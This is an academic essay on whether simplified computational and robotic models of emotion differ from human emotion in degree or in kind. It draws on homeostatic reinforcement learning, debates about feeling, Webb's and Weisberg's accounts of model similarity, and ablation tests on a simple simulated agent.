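In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, where the reward is a number that the programmer usually defines. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, calculate the reward from the state of a simulated body. In the simplest case, with one bodily level and a set point of 10,

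reward = distance from 10 before − distance from 10 after

Food that raises the level from 6 to 8 reduces the distance from 4 to 2, so the reward is +2. If the program eats the same food when the level is 10, the level rises to 12 and the distance increases from 0 to 2, so the reward is −2. If eating always earned +2, the reward would give the program no reason to stop eating.

One might expect the program to starve itself so that it could enjoy eating, but this doesn't pay. Letting the level fall from 10 to 6 costs 4, and returning to 10 earns back only 4. Reinforcement learning programs usually also count later rewards for less. If each step reduces the value of a reward to 0.9 of what it was, the detour earns −4 + 0.9 × 4 = −0.4. In general, if D₀ is the starting distance, D₁, D₂ and so on are the later distances, and γ is the discount per step,

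total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The program can't change how far from the body's ideal state it starts, so it earns the most reward by keeping its later distances from that state small. Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same task when later rewards count for less.

Their full model combines several bodily levels and can make larger deviations count disproportionately. If the program squares the distance, for example, a meal that takes the level from 6 to 8 gives a reward of 16 − 4 = 12, while the same meal taken at 8 gives only 4. The model also uses the taste of food to estimate its later effect, since a rat has to decide whether to go on eating long before it has digested anything. For a psychologist who wants to know why the fifth biscuit is less appealing than the first, this model is much better than one with a fixed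 reward.

It is less clear that anything is at stake for the program. Suppose it runs on a laptop and its level has fallen to 1, far below its set point of 10. The programmer can reset the level to 10 or change the set point to 1, and either change removes the error the program measures. If she does neither, the laptop works as before. More depended on the levels of Cañamero's agents in Gridland, because the agents could die, but a programmer could restart a dead agent.

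Making the number measure something real, such as the charge in a robot's battery, would be an improvement, but it would not by itself give the robot something at stake. A car's fuel gauge also measures something real, and an empty tank is a problem only for the driver. It might help if the robot stopped working when the number reached zero, but a laptop also stops when its battery runs out, and it works again with all its files once somebody plugs it in. Damage that nobody can repair is a more serious loss, but even that is not enough, since a sandcastle has no interest in surviving even though nobody can restore it after the tide has taken it.

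A better candidate for having something at stake is a system that uses information about its own condition to prevent a loss that would leave it unable to act. Man and Damasio's robot would qualify if it had no backup. A bacterium also qualifies, since it swims towards sugar and dies without food, but few people think a bacterium is afraid. Having something at stake in this sense may be a step towards having concerns, but it isn't enough for emotion.

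An emotion may also not have to concern the survival of whoever has it. The woman in the dark house may be more afraid for her son than for herself, and fans of the losing team at a World Cup final are devastated by a result that threatens nobody's life. Man and Damasio could reply that people care about sons and football only because evolution first made them care about staying alive. That may explain where these concerns came from, but a concern doesn't have to serve the purpose it evolved for, as the man with the spider in his bath shows. A machine might acquire concerns in some other way.

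A defender of their proposal would object that these concerns still wouldn't matter *to the machine*. If "matter" means that a concern controls what the machine attends to, remembers and does, a stored goal can matter even to an indestructible machine. If it means that failure feels bad to the machine, the objection is about feeling, and a soft, vulnerable body is relevant only if it makes feeling more likely.

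### Feeling

Vaidya sets out what he calls the naïve argument:

1. Anything that has emotions must be able to feel.
2. Machines can't feel.
3. So machines can't have emotions.

He considers machines made entirely of inorganic parts, because they are the hardest case for anyone who thinks machines can have emotions. He disputes the first premise, but only for some emotions. He thinks anger requires a judgement but no particular feeling, so a machine could be angry if it had general intelligence and access consciousness, which means that it could use the information in its reasoning and reports. He doesn't think such a machine could be in a rage, because rage requires a feeling.

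His main evidence is that people can regulate their emotions. Suppose the woman finds a real burglar, and an hour after his arrest she has calmed herself down. Her pulse is normal and she speaks evenly to the police. But she still thinks the burglar has wronged her, wants him charged and refuses his apology. We would naturally say she is still angry. If so, anger doesn't need a pounding heart or a feeling of heat at every moment.

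A critic could say that she was angry and now merely disapproves of what he did. The magistrate who hears the case may also judge that the burglar has wronged her and want him punished, without being angry. This is a problem for Vaidya, because by "essential" he means everything that an emotion requires, so the judgement has to be enough for anger. In the magistrate it apparently isn't. Vaidya could add that the woman's judgement keeps returning to her mind and affects what she notices and how she treats other people. Anger would then require coordinated change as well as a judgement, but it still wouldn't require feeling.

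Adolphs and Andler set feeling aside, though they expect a complete science of emotion to explain it eventually. They note that psychologists made progress on vision and memory before anyone could explain conscious experience. They also argue that because people report feelings in words, a science that began with feelings would have difficulty studying babies and people who have lost the ability to speak, or comparing speakers of different languages. They accept that feeling seems more central to emotion than to vision, but say that its place in the everyday concept of emotion doesn't tell scientists where to start. These are reasons for studying emotion in a particular way, so someone who thinks fear is a feeling could accept them all and still say that Adolphs and Andler are studying the causes of fear.

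Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for his work on fear in rats, moved towards that position himself. *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness* (Borotschnig, 2025) compares two of LeDoux's papers. In 2003 LeDoux discussed fear and how animals learn it, but did not deal with conscious experience. In 2017 he and Richard Brown defined fear as the conscious feeling of being in danger, and concluded that "emotions can never be unconscious". On the later definition, a rat that freezes without feeling anything shows a survival response, not fear. Both definitions fit the same facts about the rat, so this part of the dispute is about what to call "fear". Whether a state without feeling could do everything that felt fear does is a separate question.

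In *Emotion, Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Megill imagines a husband called Baxter who has no emotions. Baxter pays little attention to his wife Sally and often just stares at the floor. He forgets their anniversary and even their wedding day, because his long-term memory contains only banal events, and he may not recognise Sally when she enters the room. Megill uses Baxter to show how much emotion may contribute to thinking, particularly by helping people pick out what is relevant from everything they know. In *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, Seager develops the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's suggestion that emotion is nature's solution to the problem of finding what is relevant, because it quickly directs attention to whatever matters in a situation.

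None of this settles whether the emotion has to be felt. Megill concludes that a machine without feelings might do the same work after comparing four positions on the question. He rejects one largely on empirical grounds and argues that the other three allow for such a machine, even if feeling plays an important part in human thinking. One of his examples is software that recognises faces well enough for jails to check that they are releasing the right prisoner. The software does this without any emotional reactions, although people may recognise faces partly through theirs.

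The example shows that face recognition doesn't require feeling, though perhaps human face recognition does. A psychologist who thinks feeling helps people recognize faces should therefore include a component for it in the model. That component can reproduce the effects of feeling even if it feels nothing.

Harnad and Scherzer, in *First, Scale Up to the Robotic Turing Test, Then Worry About Feeling*, argue that feeling causes nothing, because it could do so only by a kind of telekinesis, and all the evidence is against that. *Why a disposition to feel and then to do* argues similarly that an animal has to detect damage to its tissue and either do something useful about it or learn to, but that it is hard to see why the animal would also have to feel something. But if feeling causes nothing, the woman's feeling of fear is not among the reasons she tells the police that she feels afraid, which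 is difficult to believe. A functional theorist avoids this problem by saying that the feeling is one of the states that cause her to speak.

These views make it hard to test a machine for feeling by its behaviour. According to Harnad and Scherzer, removing the feeling would not change behaviour. A functionalist would say that a system with all the functions also has the feeling. A behavioural test could reveal a missing feeling only if feeling is something beyond the other functions and also affects what the system does. Hamilton argues that Kismet and Leonardo, another MIT robot, can have emotions although they lack subjective feelings, but watching the robots would not confirm that they lack feelings.

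### Faces that nobody noticed

People can at least report whether they feel anything. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger used such reports in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior and Judgments of Value* (2005). Their participants judged whether faces with neutral expressions were male or female. Just before each of these faces appeared, the screen showed another face, happy, neutral or angry, too briefly for the participants to notice it.

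The participants then rated how they felt. In one experiment they also poured themselves a fruit drink and drank as much as they liked. Those who had arrived thirsty poured and drank more after the happy faces than after the angry ones. In a second experiment, thirsty participants who had been shown happy faces wanted more of the drink and were willing to pay more for it. The faces had much less effect on people who weren't thirsty. This fits the idea behind homeostatic reinforcement learning, that a reward depends on what the body needs at the time. The faces didn't change how people said they felt in either experiment.

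The last result is the most important and the hardest to interpret, because the participants may have had a slight feeling that faded before they rated it or was too weak to show up on the scale. They clearly didn't know why they wanted the drink, but people can have a feeling without noticing its cause. The experiments therefore give some evidence, but not proof, that a positive or negative reaction can affect behaviour without being felt.

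Such a reaction is also much more limited than fear or grief. It has valence, and it generalises, since the reaction to a smile on a screen carries over to an unrelated fruit drink. The experiments don't show that it interrupts what people are doing or changes their attention, memory and decisions together. LeDoux and Brown could accept that the reaction is unconscious and deny that it is an emotion. Adolphs and Andler wouldn't have to call it one either, because it has so few of the features they attribute to emotions.

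### The function that matters morally

Suppose a veterinary college replaces its live dogs with a robot on which students practise handling injured animals. When a student presses on the robot's broken leg, it yelps and pulls away. It then limps, eats less, avoids that student the next day and calms down when stroked. For teaching, it may be as good as a live dog. If it also feels nothing, this simplification has removed the only thing that matters morally, which is the pain that made it wrong to use live dogs.

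Conversely, a system with no face, no voice and no way of pulling away from anything might still suffer. It would be useless for teaching, and a psychologist might reject it as a model of pain, but its capacity to suffer would give us a reason not to hurt it. "The function that matters" can therefore mean what matters morally or what matters scientifically, and a modeller can preserve one without the other.

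This argument assumes that felt suffering is what matters, and that behaviour can continue without it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Qualia* gives a reason to take the second assumption seriously. Even after scientists have explained how a system processes sights and sounds, they can still ask why the processing comes with any experience. But this open question doesn't show that the processing could occur without the experience. People could once ask why heat comes with moving molecules, although neither occurs without the other.

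Functionalists have a more direct reply, which depends on whether "every function" means only outward functions or internal ones too. They can agree that something that merely behaves like a dog may feel nothing, as Block's lookup table suggests. But a dog's pain is bad for it partly because the pain takes over the dog's attention, keeps it from resting and makes it want the pain to stop. If the robot had all of these states, connected as they are in the dog, a functionalist would say that it suffered and that the college had gained nothing by replacing the dogs. William Lycan's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (National Humanities Center, 2009) adds that objections to experience in machines count equally against experience in human beings, so someone who finds it absurd that circuits could suffer should find it just as absurd that neurons do.

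Borotschnig tries to reduce the risk without deciding who is right. In the latest version of the paper (2026), he asks whether a machine can have emotion-like control without the features that leading theories associate with access consciousness. He describes an agent that moves through a crowd and needs both company and independence. The agent first categorises its situation, for example as "moderately crowded". The distance between its needs and their targets then produces a positive or negative state and an urge towards a general policy, such as approaching or avoiding others. Its memory supplies a second state and a second urge based on how similar situations turned out. The agent combines the states and urges, chooses a movement, checks whether its needs are closer to their targets and stores the result.

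Borotschnig then imposes four restrictions:

- No part of the system makes information of every kind available to all the other parts.
- Nothing in it represents the agent's own internal states as states that it has.
- It doesn't assemble its memories into a life story.
- Learning in one component doesn't reshape the others.

A screen attached to the agent may display a value such as "fear = 0.8", but the agent must not use the display as an input. The agent may have a mood, which is a running average that keeps 90 to 99 per cent of its previous value at each step. The agent's memory returns only a hunch about what to do, not the events behind it.

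Borotschnig's example shows that a controller of this kind is possible. He sums it up as "too simple to be conscious yet rich enough to be emotional", but warns against taking the phrase too literally. Neither meeting nor breaking the restrictions proves whether a system is conscious. The restrictions also limit how much of emotion the controller models. It looks up memories only by the present situation, never by its mood, whereas gloomy people tend to remember other gloomy occasions. A psychologist using such a controller to study that tendency would have to relax some of the design's precautions.

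An earlier version of the paper conjectured that a fear-like state matters morally only if the system can become aware of it. The 2026 version leaves felt experience outside the analysis and assumes only that adding the features of access consciousness makes felt experience somewhat more likely. This assumption is important because, if felt suffering is what matters morally, the restrictions help only if they make suffering less likely. A rabbit in a trap may suffer without having a life story or thinking that it is suffering. If so, leaving those two features out of a machine doesn't guarantee that the machine won't suffer.

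## Whether a simplified model differs in degree or in kind

Every artificial system described so far leaves out most of human emotion. Its builder can say that what remains is a small amount of emotion, while a critic can say that it is a different kind of thing.

Two systems differ in degree when both have a feature but one has less of it. If a robot's state of alarm lasts twenty seconds and a person's lasts twenty minutes, both states persist, but the robot's is shorter. A difference in kind can arise in at least three ways.

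A simplified model may lack an essential component of an emotion, in which case it differs in kind. A drone that keeps no records, for example, can't be even slightly wary of the courtyard where it crashed last week. People with different theories will disagree about which components are essential.

A model may lack a dimension of emotion, as when a program can't distinguish guilt from shame. Zare treats that as a complete gap, but accepts that emotional organisation comes in degrees, because a system can have states that register good and bad without having embodied fear or autobiographical shame. A system can therefore differ from a person in degree in one respect and in kind in another.

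Behaviour may also change abruptly below some level of complexity. Suppose the woman in the dark house needs five moves to get out of the front door, and the first four take her closer to the burglar. A program that compares sequences of five moves always finds the way out, but one that compares sequences of four finds only that every route towards the door ends nearer to him, so it never leaves the bedroom. A researcher could look for such a threshold by removing a little of the program at a time.

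"Only in degree" could also mean either that a system has a faint emotion or that it is a rough model of a strong one. The psychologist's equation for fear is a rough model and has no fear at all, just as a map of Scotland that shows few towns is not a smaller Scotland.

### From frogs to robots

The argument that simple systems have emotions to a lesser degree runs roughly as follows:

1. The features of emotion, such as scaling and persistence, come in degrees.
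2. Simpler animals have fewer of these features, or weaker forms of them.
3. No sharp line divides the animals that have emotions from those that don't.
4. So simple animals have emotions too, only to a lesser degree.
5. A simple artificial model has a few of the same features in a weak form.
6. So it lies at the low end of the same scale.

The neuroscientist Jean-Marc Fellous has defended extending the concept of emotion from humans to simple animals and to machines. Fellous (2004) argues in *From Human Emotions to Robot Emotions* that if a sharp line separated species with emotions from those without, some species would have emotions while its immediate predecessor had none. Scientists could then compare the genes or nervous systems of the two and find the one thing that emotion requires. He thinks such a pair is unlikely to exist because evolution works gradually. Prairie voles form social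 attachments, while the very similar mountain voles don't. This could mean that only prairie voles love, but mountain voles may show love in some other way. Both species have fear in any case, so the line doesn't fall between them.

Fellous concludes that frogs have emotions, at least functionally. Fear helps both frogs and people protect themselves and escape, and both release certain stress hormones when afraid. He calls the frog's states "frog-emotions" because the mechanisms differ in many ways and a word like "fear" carries human associations.

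Fellous concedes that this reasoning doesn't extend to robots, which share no ancestors with us, so for them he argues from function. When scientists understand an organ well enough, they can work out principles that don't depend on what it is made of, and engineers can then build it in plastic and silicon. Fellous accepts that simulating a heart is different from being one, but an artificial heart pumps blood, and a patient who has one will say that he has a heart. Fellous expects that a similar understanding of emotion will let engineers build robot emotions.

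Fellous proposes that emotion carries simplified messages that have a large effect. Everyone who hears a scream reacts, even though the scream alone doesn't reveal its cause. A diffuse release of norepinephrine in the brain is an equally simple signal, and it changes how easily neurons over a wide area become active. Fellous names three functions of this sort that engineers can build: expressing emotion to others, assigning resources and priorities, and loosening the link between stimulus and response. Boredom serves the last function by stopping us from processing the same thing in the same way forever.

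Some computers and robots already have such functions. Fellous calls them "engineering hacks" because they have little to do with one another. For example, a robot may divert power to its motors without changing its facial expression. He thinks the design of an emotional system begins only when the functions interact and improve one another. This condition weakens the inference from premise 5 to the conclusion, because if Fellous is right, a robot with three unconnected functions doesn't have more emotion than a robot with two.

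### Where the argument can fail

Two things can differ in kind even if there is no sharp line between them. Birds descend from animals that couldn't fly, and probably nobody could identify the first one that could, but a tortoise can't fly even to a small degree. If gradual descent left only differences of degree, then bacteria would have emotions too, and so would the molecules they came from. Premise 3 supports only the conclusion that there are borderline cases. The hormones and the shared function are better evidence that frogs are afraid.

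The first premise is also compatible with a difference in kind, because a feature that comes in degrees can be absent altogether. The crying doll has no persistent distress, since its sobbing depends only on which way up it is. Small differences in the parts can also make the whole different in kind. In the pair of equations for fear and a pounding heart, each quantity keeps half its level every minute and adds 0.3 of the other's, so both fade. If that 0.3 were 0.49 in one woman and 0.51 in another, both quantities would still fade in the first woman but would grow in the second.

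| | Influence 0.49 | Influence 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Change per minute | −1 per cent | +1 per cent |
| Fear after three minutes | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Fear after five hours | 0.05 | about 20 |

A real body would cap fear long before it reached 20, but one woman would still calm down by herself and the other wouldn't. Nobody could tell them apart in the first few minutes. A slight difference in the strength of the link leads to a difference in kind, because it determines whether the fear subsides without help.

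Fellous's comparison with the heart has a similar weakness. A heart that pumps at half strength is a weak heart, but a heart without valves pushes blood backwards as well as forwards and moves very little of it round the body. Surgeons know that a heart needs valves because they know what it has to do, whereas researchers haven't agreed on what emotion has to do. Fellous reports that one researcher credits emotion with ten functions, and he says it is still an open question how many of the proposed functions require emotion and how many a robot needs. Until researchers know more, an engineer who leaves something out of a model can't be sure whether the result is a weaker version of emotion or lacks something emotion requires.

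A different problem arises when a system, such as a language model, resembles us because it learned from our descriptions of ourselves. Frogs didn't learn from those descriptions, so a likeness between their fear and ours suggests common ancestry or a common problem to solve. A photograph of the woman looks more like her than her sister does, but that doesn't make the photograph closer to being a person. Likewise, a close match between a language model's emotion map and ours doesn't place the model between the frog and the woman. It might belong there for other reasons, such as how its states affect the rest of its processing.

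In an earlier paper that Cañamero quotes, the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs asked for criteria for attributing emotion to robots that go beyond duplicated behaviour. He thought these criteria would have to come from a theory of what emotions are. Cañamero agrees but warns that this approach can be circular. If a theorist defines emotion by three features and then concludes that only systems with those features have emotions, the theorist has discovered nothing about the excluded systems. She suggests also drawing criteria from a comparison of several disciplines. That would make the choice of criteria less arbitrary, though different disciplines can share a mistake.

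### Seven ways in which a model can be simple

A model can be simple in more than one way, a distinction missing from the argument so far. Webb (2001), in *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?*, lists seven dimensions on which models of animals can differ. She starts from the animal itself, recalling an old remark that the best material model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. A model can differ from the cat on any of the seven dimensions. The last column of the table applies them to the pair of equations for fear and the heart.

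| Dimension | What Webb asks | Fear and heart equations |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the model produce hypotheses about a real biological system? | Yes: they predict what a drug that calms the heart will do to fear |
| Level | What are its basic units? | Whole states, with no neurons |
| Generality | How many real systems does it apply to? | Unknown until someone tests other people and species |
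| Abstraction | How much detail does it leave out? | Nearly everything |
| Structural accuracy | Does its mechanism work as the real one does? | Unknown; the drug experiment would help to tell |
| Performance match | Does it behave like the real system? | Only if people's fear really does fade by a fifth a minute |
| Medium | What is it built from? | Arithmetic |

Webb keeps the dimensions separate because researchers often confuse them. Using artificial neurons doesn't in itself make a model relevant to biology, and she remarks that most robots with neural networks have little to do with understanding biology. An abstract model isn't necessarily general. Describing a neuron by the electric currents across its membrane is more detailed than describing it by its firing rate, but the first description applies to more neurons because some never fire. A detailed model can be inaccurate if its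 details are wrong. A physical robot can be more abstract than a computer program. For example, a two-wheeled robot is a simpler model of movement than a six-legged simulation.

A large simplification on one dimension may therefore make a model no worse on another. Desert ants use landmarks to find their way home, and an older theory held that they store a snapshot of the surroundings. Researchers built a robot that found its way in the same part of the Sahara, then showed that it could reproduce the ants' homing even when it stored only a single averaged direction instead of the whole snapshot. Other simplifications leave out something that matters for the model's purpose, and we can't distinguish them from harmless ones by how much detail they omit. Webb, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Abraham Kaplan, says that in such cases the modeller has "simplified in the wrong way".

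Performance can't settle the question by itself either, since a match in behaviour never proves a match in mechanism. Webb thinks a match still supports the hypothesis behind the model if it is better than any rival's and unlikely to be a coincidence. A mismatch can be just as useful. Some researchers had suggested that lobsters follow a smell by comparing its strength at their two antennules at each moment. Others built a robot that worked this way and tested it in the lobster's own tank, and the results ruled the idea out.

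*Can robots without Hebbian plasticity make good models of adaptive behaviour?* (2001), a commentary on Webb's paper, sets a stricter standard. It requires every variable and mechanism in a model to have a real counterpart, and the internal states to stand for processes in the nervous system. EMA would fail this test without any comparison with a person, because its ratings of desirability and control don't stand for any known neural process. Webb's own standard is more useful for emotion. She holds that no one position on the seven dimensions is correct, and that modellers should say which they have chosen and why. Under that standard, anyone who says a model differs from a frightened person only in degree has to say on which dimension.

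### Weisberg's measure of similarity

Webb doesn't combine her dimensions into a single score, but the philosopher Michael Weisberg offers one for the similarity between a model and its target, the real system it represents. His example is a model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling, who put dimes and nickels on a chessboard to stand for residents of two races. A resident moved to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of the same race. In a computer version with 2,000 residents, the population sorted itself into large separate clusters within fourteen steps, although the rule didn't require segregated neighbourhoods. Philadelphia is segregated too, but its streets don't form a perfect grid and its people don't all follow one rule. In *Getting Serious About Similarity*, Weisberg (2012) tries to say exactly what makes such a distorted model similar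 to the city.

He starts from the work of the psychologist Amos Tversky, who objected to treating similarity as distance on a map. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, but Tversky's participants judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, therefore represented each thing as a collection of features:

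similarity of a to b = θ × shared features − α × features of a alone − β × features of b alone

Suppose people can think of three features that the countries share, one that only North Korea has, and five that only China has. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.8 − 1 = 1.2. The similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 4 − 0.2 = −1.2. These numbers are invented, but they show how the order of comparison can matter.

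Weisberg divides the features into attributes and mechanisms. Attributes are states and patterns, such as clusters of neighbours of the same race, and mechanisms are the rules that produce them, such as the rule for moving. If M stands for the model's features, T for the target's, and the small letters a and m for attributes and mechanisms, the unweighted score is

S = (|Mₐ ∩ Tₐ| + |Mₘ ∩ Tₘ|) / (|Mₐ ∩ Tₐ| + |Mₘ ∩ Tₘ| + |Mₐ − Tₐ| + |Mₘ − Tₘ| + |Tₐ − Mₐ| + |Tₘ − Mₘ|)

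The score is the number of features that the model and target share, divided by the number that at least one of them has. It is 1 if they share every feature on the list and 0 if they share none.

A modeller can weight each term to suit her goal. Someone who wants a complete and undistorted copy counts all of them. Someone who only wants to show one way a pattern could arise, as Schelling did, can ignore the mechanism terms, because any plausible mechanism will do. The designer of an animated character might also count only attributes. A psychologist who wants to know why people get angrier when they have more control can't ignore the mechanisms, because she is asking about them.

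### Two machines and six features

Two invented machines show how much depends on the weights. The first, an expressive robot for a hotel lobby, evaluates what guests do against its goal of keeping them happy and shows the result on its face, but the evaluation vanishes as soon as the guest stops talking, and nothing else in the robot changes. The second is a forager, a simulated animal that collects pellets. When a shadow passes, a number called "alarm" rises, then takes a minute to fade. Until the alarm fades, the forager attends to open spaces, stops eating, stores more detail about where it is and stays near cover. Only shadows raise the alarm. The forager has no face, no goals to judge events by and no bodily levels to keep in balance.

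Suppose people have all six features on the list: expression, appraisal, persistence, generalisation, coordinated change and bodily regulation. The robot has expression and appraisal, and the forager has persistence and coordinated change. The example omits features that only the machines have, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Weights | Expressive robot | Simple forager |
|---|---|---|
| All six features count 1 | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 |
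| Persistence and coordinated change count 3 | 2/10 = 0.2 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Expression and appraisal count 3 | 6/10 = 0.6 | 2/10 = 0.2 |

Changing only the weights can make either machine score three times as high as the other for similarity to a person. If persistence and coordinated change each had a weight of 18, the forager would score 36/40, or 0.9. Counting features that the example ignores would also change the scores. If the robot had four that people lack, its score with equal weights would drop from 2/6 to 2/10.

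This doesn't make the choice of weights arbitrary. In the best case, Weisberg says, an established theory determines which features matter most. Where theory is weak, scientists can reasonably disagree but still argue about which weights suit a given goal. The second row is clearly better than the third for a psychologist who wants to know how alarm disrupts eating, while a hotel manager choosing a receptionist has good reason to prefer the third. But if the person asking has no particular purpose in mind, the weights can't determine which machine is closer to human emotion.

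The score also hides differences in kind, because a high value for one feature can compensate for a zero in another. The forager entirely lacks four of the features, so its 0.6 does not mean that it has 60 per cent of an emotion. If appraisal is essential to fear, the forager has no fear, however persistent it is. A car with no engine would also be almost complete if measured by its number of parts. Anyone who believes a feature is necessary should check for it separately before adding up the scores.

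### What counts as a shared feature

The score also depends on how finely the list divides the features. Suppose the psychologist replaces "coordinated change" with four entries, for changes in attention, memory, decision and action. The list now has nine features, and with equal weights the forager scores 5/9 (about 0.56) and the robot 2/9 (about 0.22). Weisberg accepts that scientists must settle the list from context and past practice before they measure anything. The philosopher Nelson Goodman was more sceptical. Given a green square, a red square and a red circle, he saw no obvious pair more alike than the others, and he thought the same problem affects every general measure of similarity.

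Even with an agreed list of features, someone has to decide when a model and its target share one. Suppose the woman stays suspicious of noises for sixty minutes, and the forager, altered so that its alarm lasts longer, stays alarmed for forty-five. Khosrowi (2018), in *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, considers three rules for deciding when a feature is shared and finds problems with each.

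If shared features must be identical, the two durations don't count as shared, and many successful models will score surprisingly low. One could avoid this by describing the feature as "lasting as long as the woman's suspicion, give or take fifteen minutes", which would be true of both. But the philosopher Wendy Parker, whose criticism Khosrowi develops, considers this an odd way to describe a feature. She thinks it is sometimes more natural to say that the features are similar enough.

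If the features only have to be close enough in quantity, somebody must decide how close. Engineers who test a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel can use physics to work out how exactly its shape must match. Economists who simulate a stock market have no such theory for how precisely they must set the speed at which traders learn, and they built the simulation partly to find out. People who model emotion usually lack such a theory too. Closeness in quantity also makes little sense for a feature such as which goals an appraisal takes into account.

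If the features only have to be similar enough, the measure explains the similarity of the whole by the similarity of its parts, so it relies on the notion Weisberg wanted to explain.

The value of getting one feature right also depends on the others. In Khosrowi's market example, a perfectly accurate learning speed may be useless if the simulated traders have absurd attitudes to risk. Parker similarly doubts that one can weight features separately. In a model of emotion, alarm that lasts as long as a person's is worth little if it changes nothing during that time, as is a perfectly coordinated change that ends in a thousandth of a second. Either would still raise the model's score on the measure. A robot with all six features in six unconnected modules would get a full score, though Fellous would dismiss it as a collection of hacks.

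Khosrowi would keep the counting but allow different rules for different features. Scientists could compare the duration of a fear by closeness in quantity and a facial expression by similarity. For a map of emotions, the structure might need to match, with each relation on one map corresponding to a relation on the other. He admits that this doesn't fully solve the problem when scientists know little about the target, because they may not be able to tell which features are close enough until the model has succeeded or failed.

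These objections are serious for anyone who reads the score as an amount of emotion, but less so for anyone who uses it only to clarify a disagreement. Two researchers who disagree about the robot and the forager can write down their lists and weights and see whether they disagree about the machines or about what a model of emotion is for.

### Natural kinds and clusters

Which features deserve the most weight depends partly on what sort of category emotion is. Philosophers call a category a natural kind if its members share something that explains their other similarities. For example, every gold atom has seventy-nine protons, which explains how gold behaves, and an atom with seventy-eight is platinum. If emotion were a natural kind, a machine would either have the shared mechanism or lack it. Two systems with the mechanism might differ only in degree, but a system without it would differ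 from them in kind, however many outward features it reproduced.

The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued in *What Emotions Really Are* (1997) that emotion as a whole isn't a natural kind, because the everyday word covers states that need quite different explanations. He calls brief episodes of fear, anger, disgust or surprise affect programs, which are automatic, coordinated responses inherited from ancestors we share with other animals. He excludes guilt and envy, which involve much more thought. If he is right, there is no single scale on which a model could have a lesser degree of human emotion. EMA, for example, produces both fear and guilt by one process of appraisal, so it might be a fair model of guilt but the wrong sort of model for sudden fear, and adding more ratings wouldn't fix that.

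Classifying by descent also affects how we compare frogs with robots. A bat's wing and a human arm look different but come from the same ancestral limb, while a fly's wing does similar work to a bat's but has a separate origin. By this standard, a frog's fear and a woman's could be forms of one thing that differ in degree. A robot's alarm would be like the fly's wing, different in kind even if it worked perfectly. Fellous could reply that he cares about what a state does, not where it came from. Both ways of classifying are legitimate, since a surgeon will count an artificial heart as a heart and a biologist tracing the evolution of hearts will not. Even if the robot's alarm is different in kind, the robot could still be a good model of the frog, just as engineers have learned about one kind of wing by studying another.

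On a cluster view, emotions tend to have most of the features on some list, but no single feature is required. Adolphs and Andler's account works roughly this way. This view fits the claim "only in degree" best, because a system with more of the features is a clearer case of emotion. But it doesn't rank all systems on a single scale. The expressive robot and the forager each have two of the six features and none in common, so someone who heard only that each was "slightly emotional" wouldn't know what either of them does.

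The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a stricter kind of cluster, in which an underlying mechanism tends to keep the features together. His account makes natural kinds and clusters less different than the contrast suggests. Interbreeding and common descent, for example, help explain why members of a species share many features, even though no single feature belongs to every member. If emotion is a cluster of this sort, an engineer who adds expression, appraisal and persistence one by one has reproduced some of the features but not the mechanism that holds them together in animals. The forager may then be closer to fear than a machine with five separate features, because both of the forager's features come from the same number. To show that its alarm differs from the woman's fear only in degree, someone would still have to show that a similar mechanism connects the features in her, which can't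 be done by counting shared features.

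## How to test whether simplification has removed a function

A modeller can test whether a missing feature matters by removing it from a working model that has it and seeing what the model can no longer do. Researchers call this an ablation, and its results are easy to misread. Suppose an engineer removes the alarm from the simulated forager and the forager dies sooner. The alarm may have protected it from predators, or may have helped only by reducing the time it spent in the open. The engineer may also have chosen every other setting with the alarm in place, so that removing almost any part would have done harm.

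The following procedure helps to separate these possibilities:

1. Name the function, by stating what brings the state about and what it changes.
2. Predict which tasks will fail without it and which will not.
3. Compare the full model with the simplified model, and with a control that costs as much to run as the full model but has no emotion.
4. Include situations that played no part in choosing the model's settings.
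5. Remove the feature a little at a time, and note whether performance declines smoothly or breaks.

Much of this comes from *How to Determine the Utility of Emotions* (Scheutz, 2004). Scheutz wanted researchers to define an emotion by what an agent's architecture can do, build agents with and without that emotion, and compare them over a range of settings and environments.

A label such as "surprise" isn't enough for the first step. Scheutz mentions a program in which loud noises trigger a state called "surprise". Human surprise involves a violated expectation, so "startle" would have been a better word. A test that used only loud noises would not have exposed the mistake. The prediction has to come before the test because almost any damage to a complicated program makes something worse, and researchers may be tempted to decide afterwards that whatever got worse was the emotion's function.

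### An agent that hides from a fox

Suppose an agent gathers seeds in a field that a fox sometimes visits. At each step it receives a signal between 0 and 1, depending on how clearly it detects the fox, and it calculates a threat level:

threat now = the larger of the current signal and 0.7 × the previous threat

The agent hides while its threat level is at least 0.3, and it can't gather seeds while hiding. After one clear sighting and then nothing, the threat level falls from 1 to 0.7, 0.49, 0.343 and then 0.24, so the agent hides for four steps. A simplified version without persistence uses only the current signal as its threat level, so it hides for one step.

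If the tester shows each agent a fox and checks only whether it hides at that moment, both agents pass. She could repeat this one-step test a thousand times and conclude that persistence does nothing.

Now suppose the fox comes every twenty steps, stays for four, and is visible only when it arrives. The control agent hides for four randomly chosen steps in every twenty, so it gives up as many seeds as the full agent.

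| Agent | Steps hidden out of 20 | Steps exposed while the fox is there |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | 0 |
| No persistence | 1 | 3 |
| Random hiding | 4 | 3.2 on average |

The full agent must be safer because it hides at the right time, not because it hides more, since the control hides just as much and does slightly worse than the agent with no persistence. The result also depends on how long the fox stays. If the fox always left after one step, the simplified agent would be just as safe as the full agent and could gather seeds for nineteen steps instead of sixteen.

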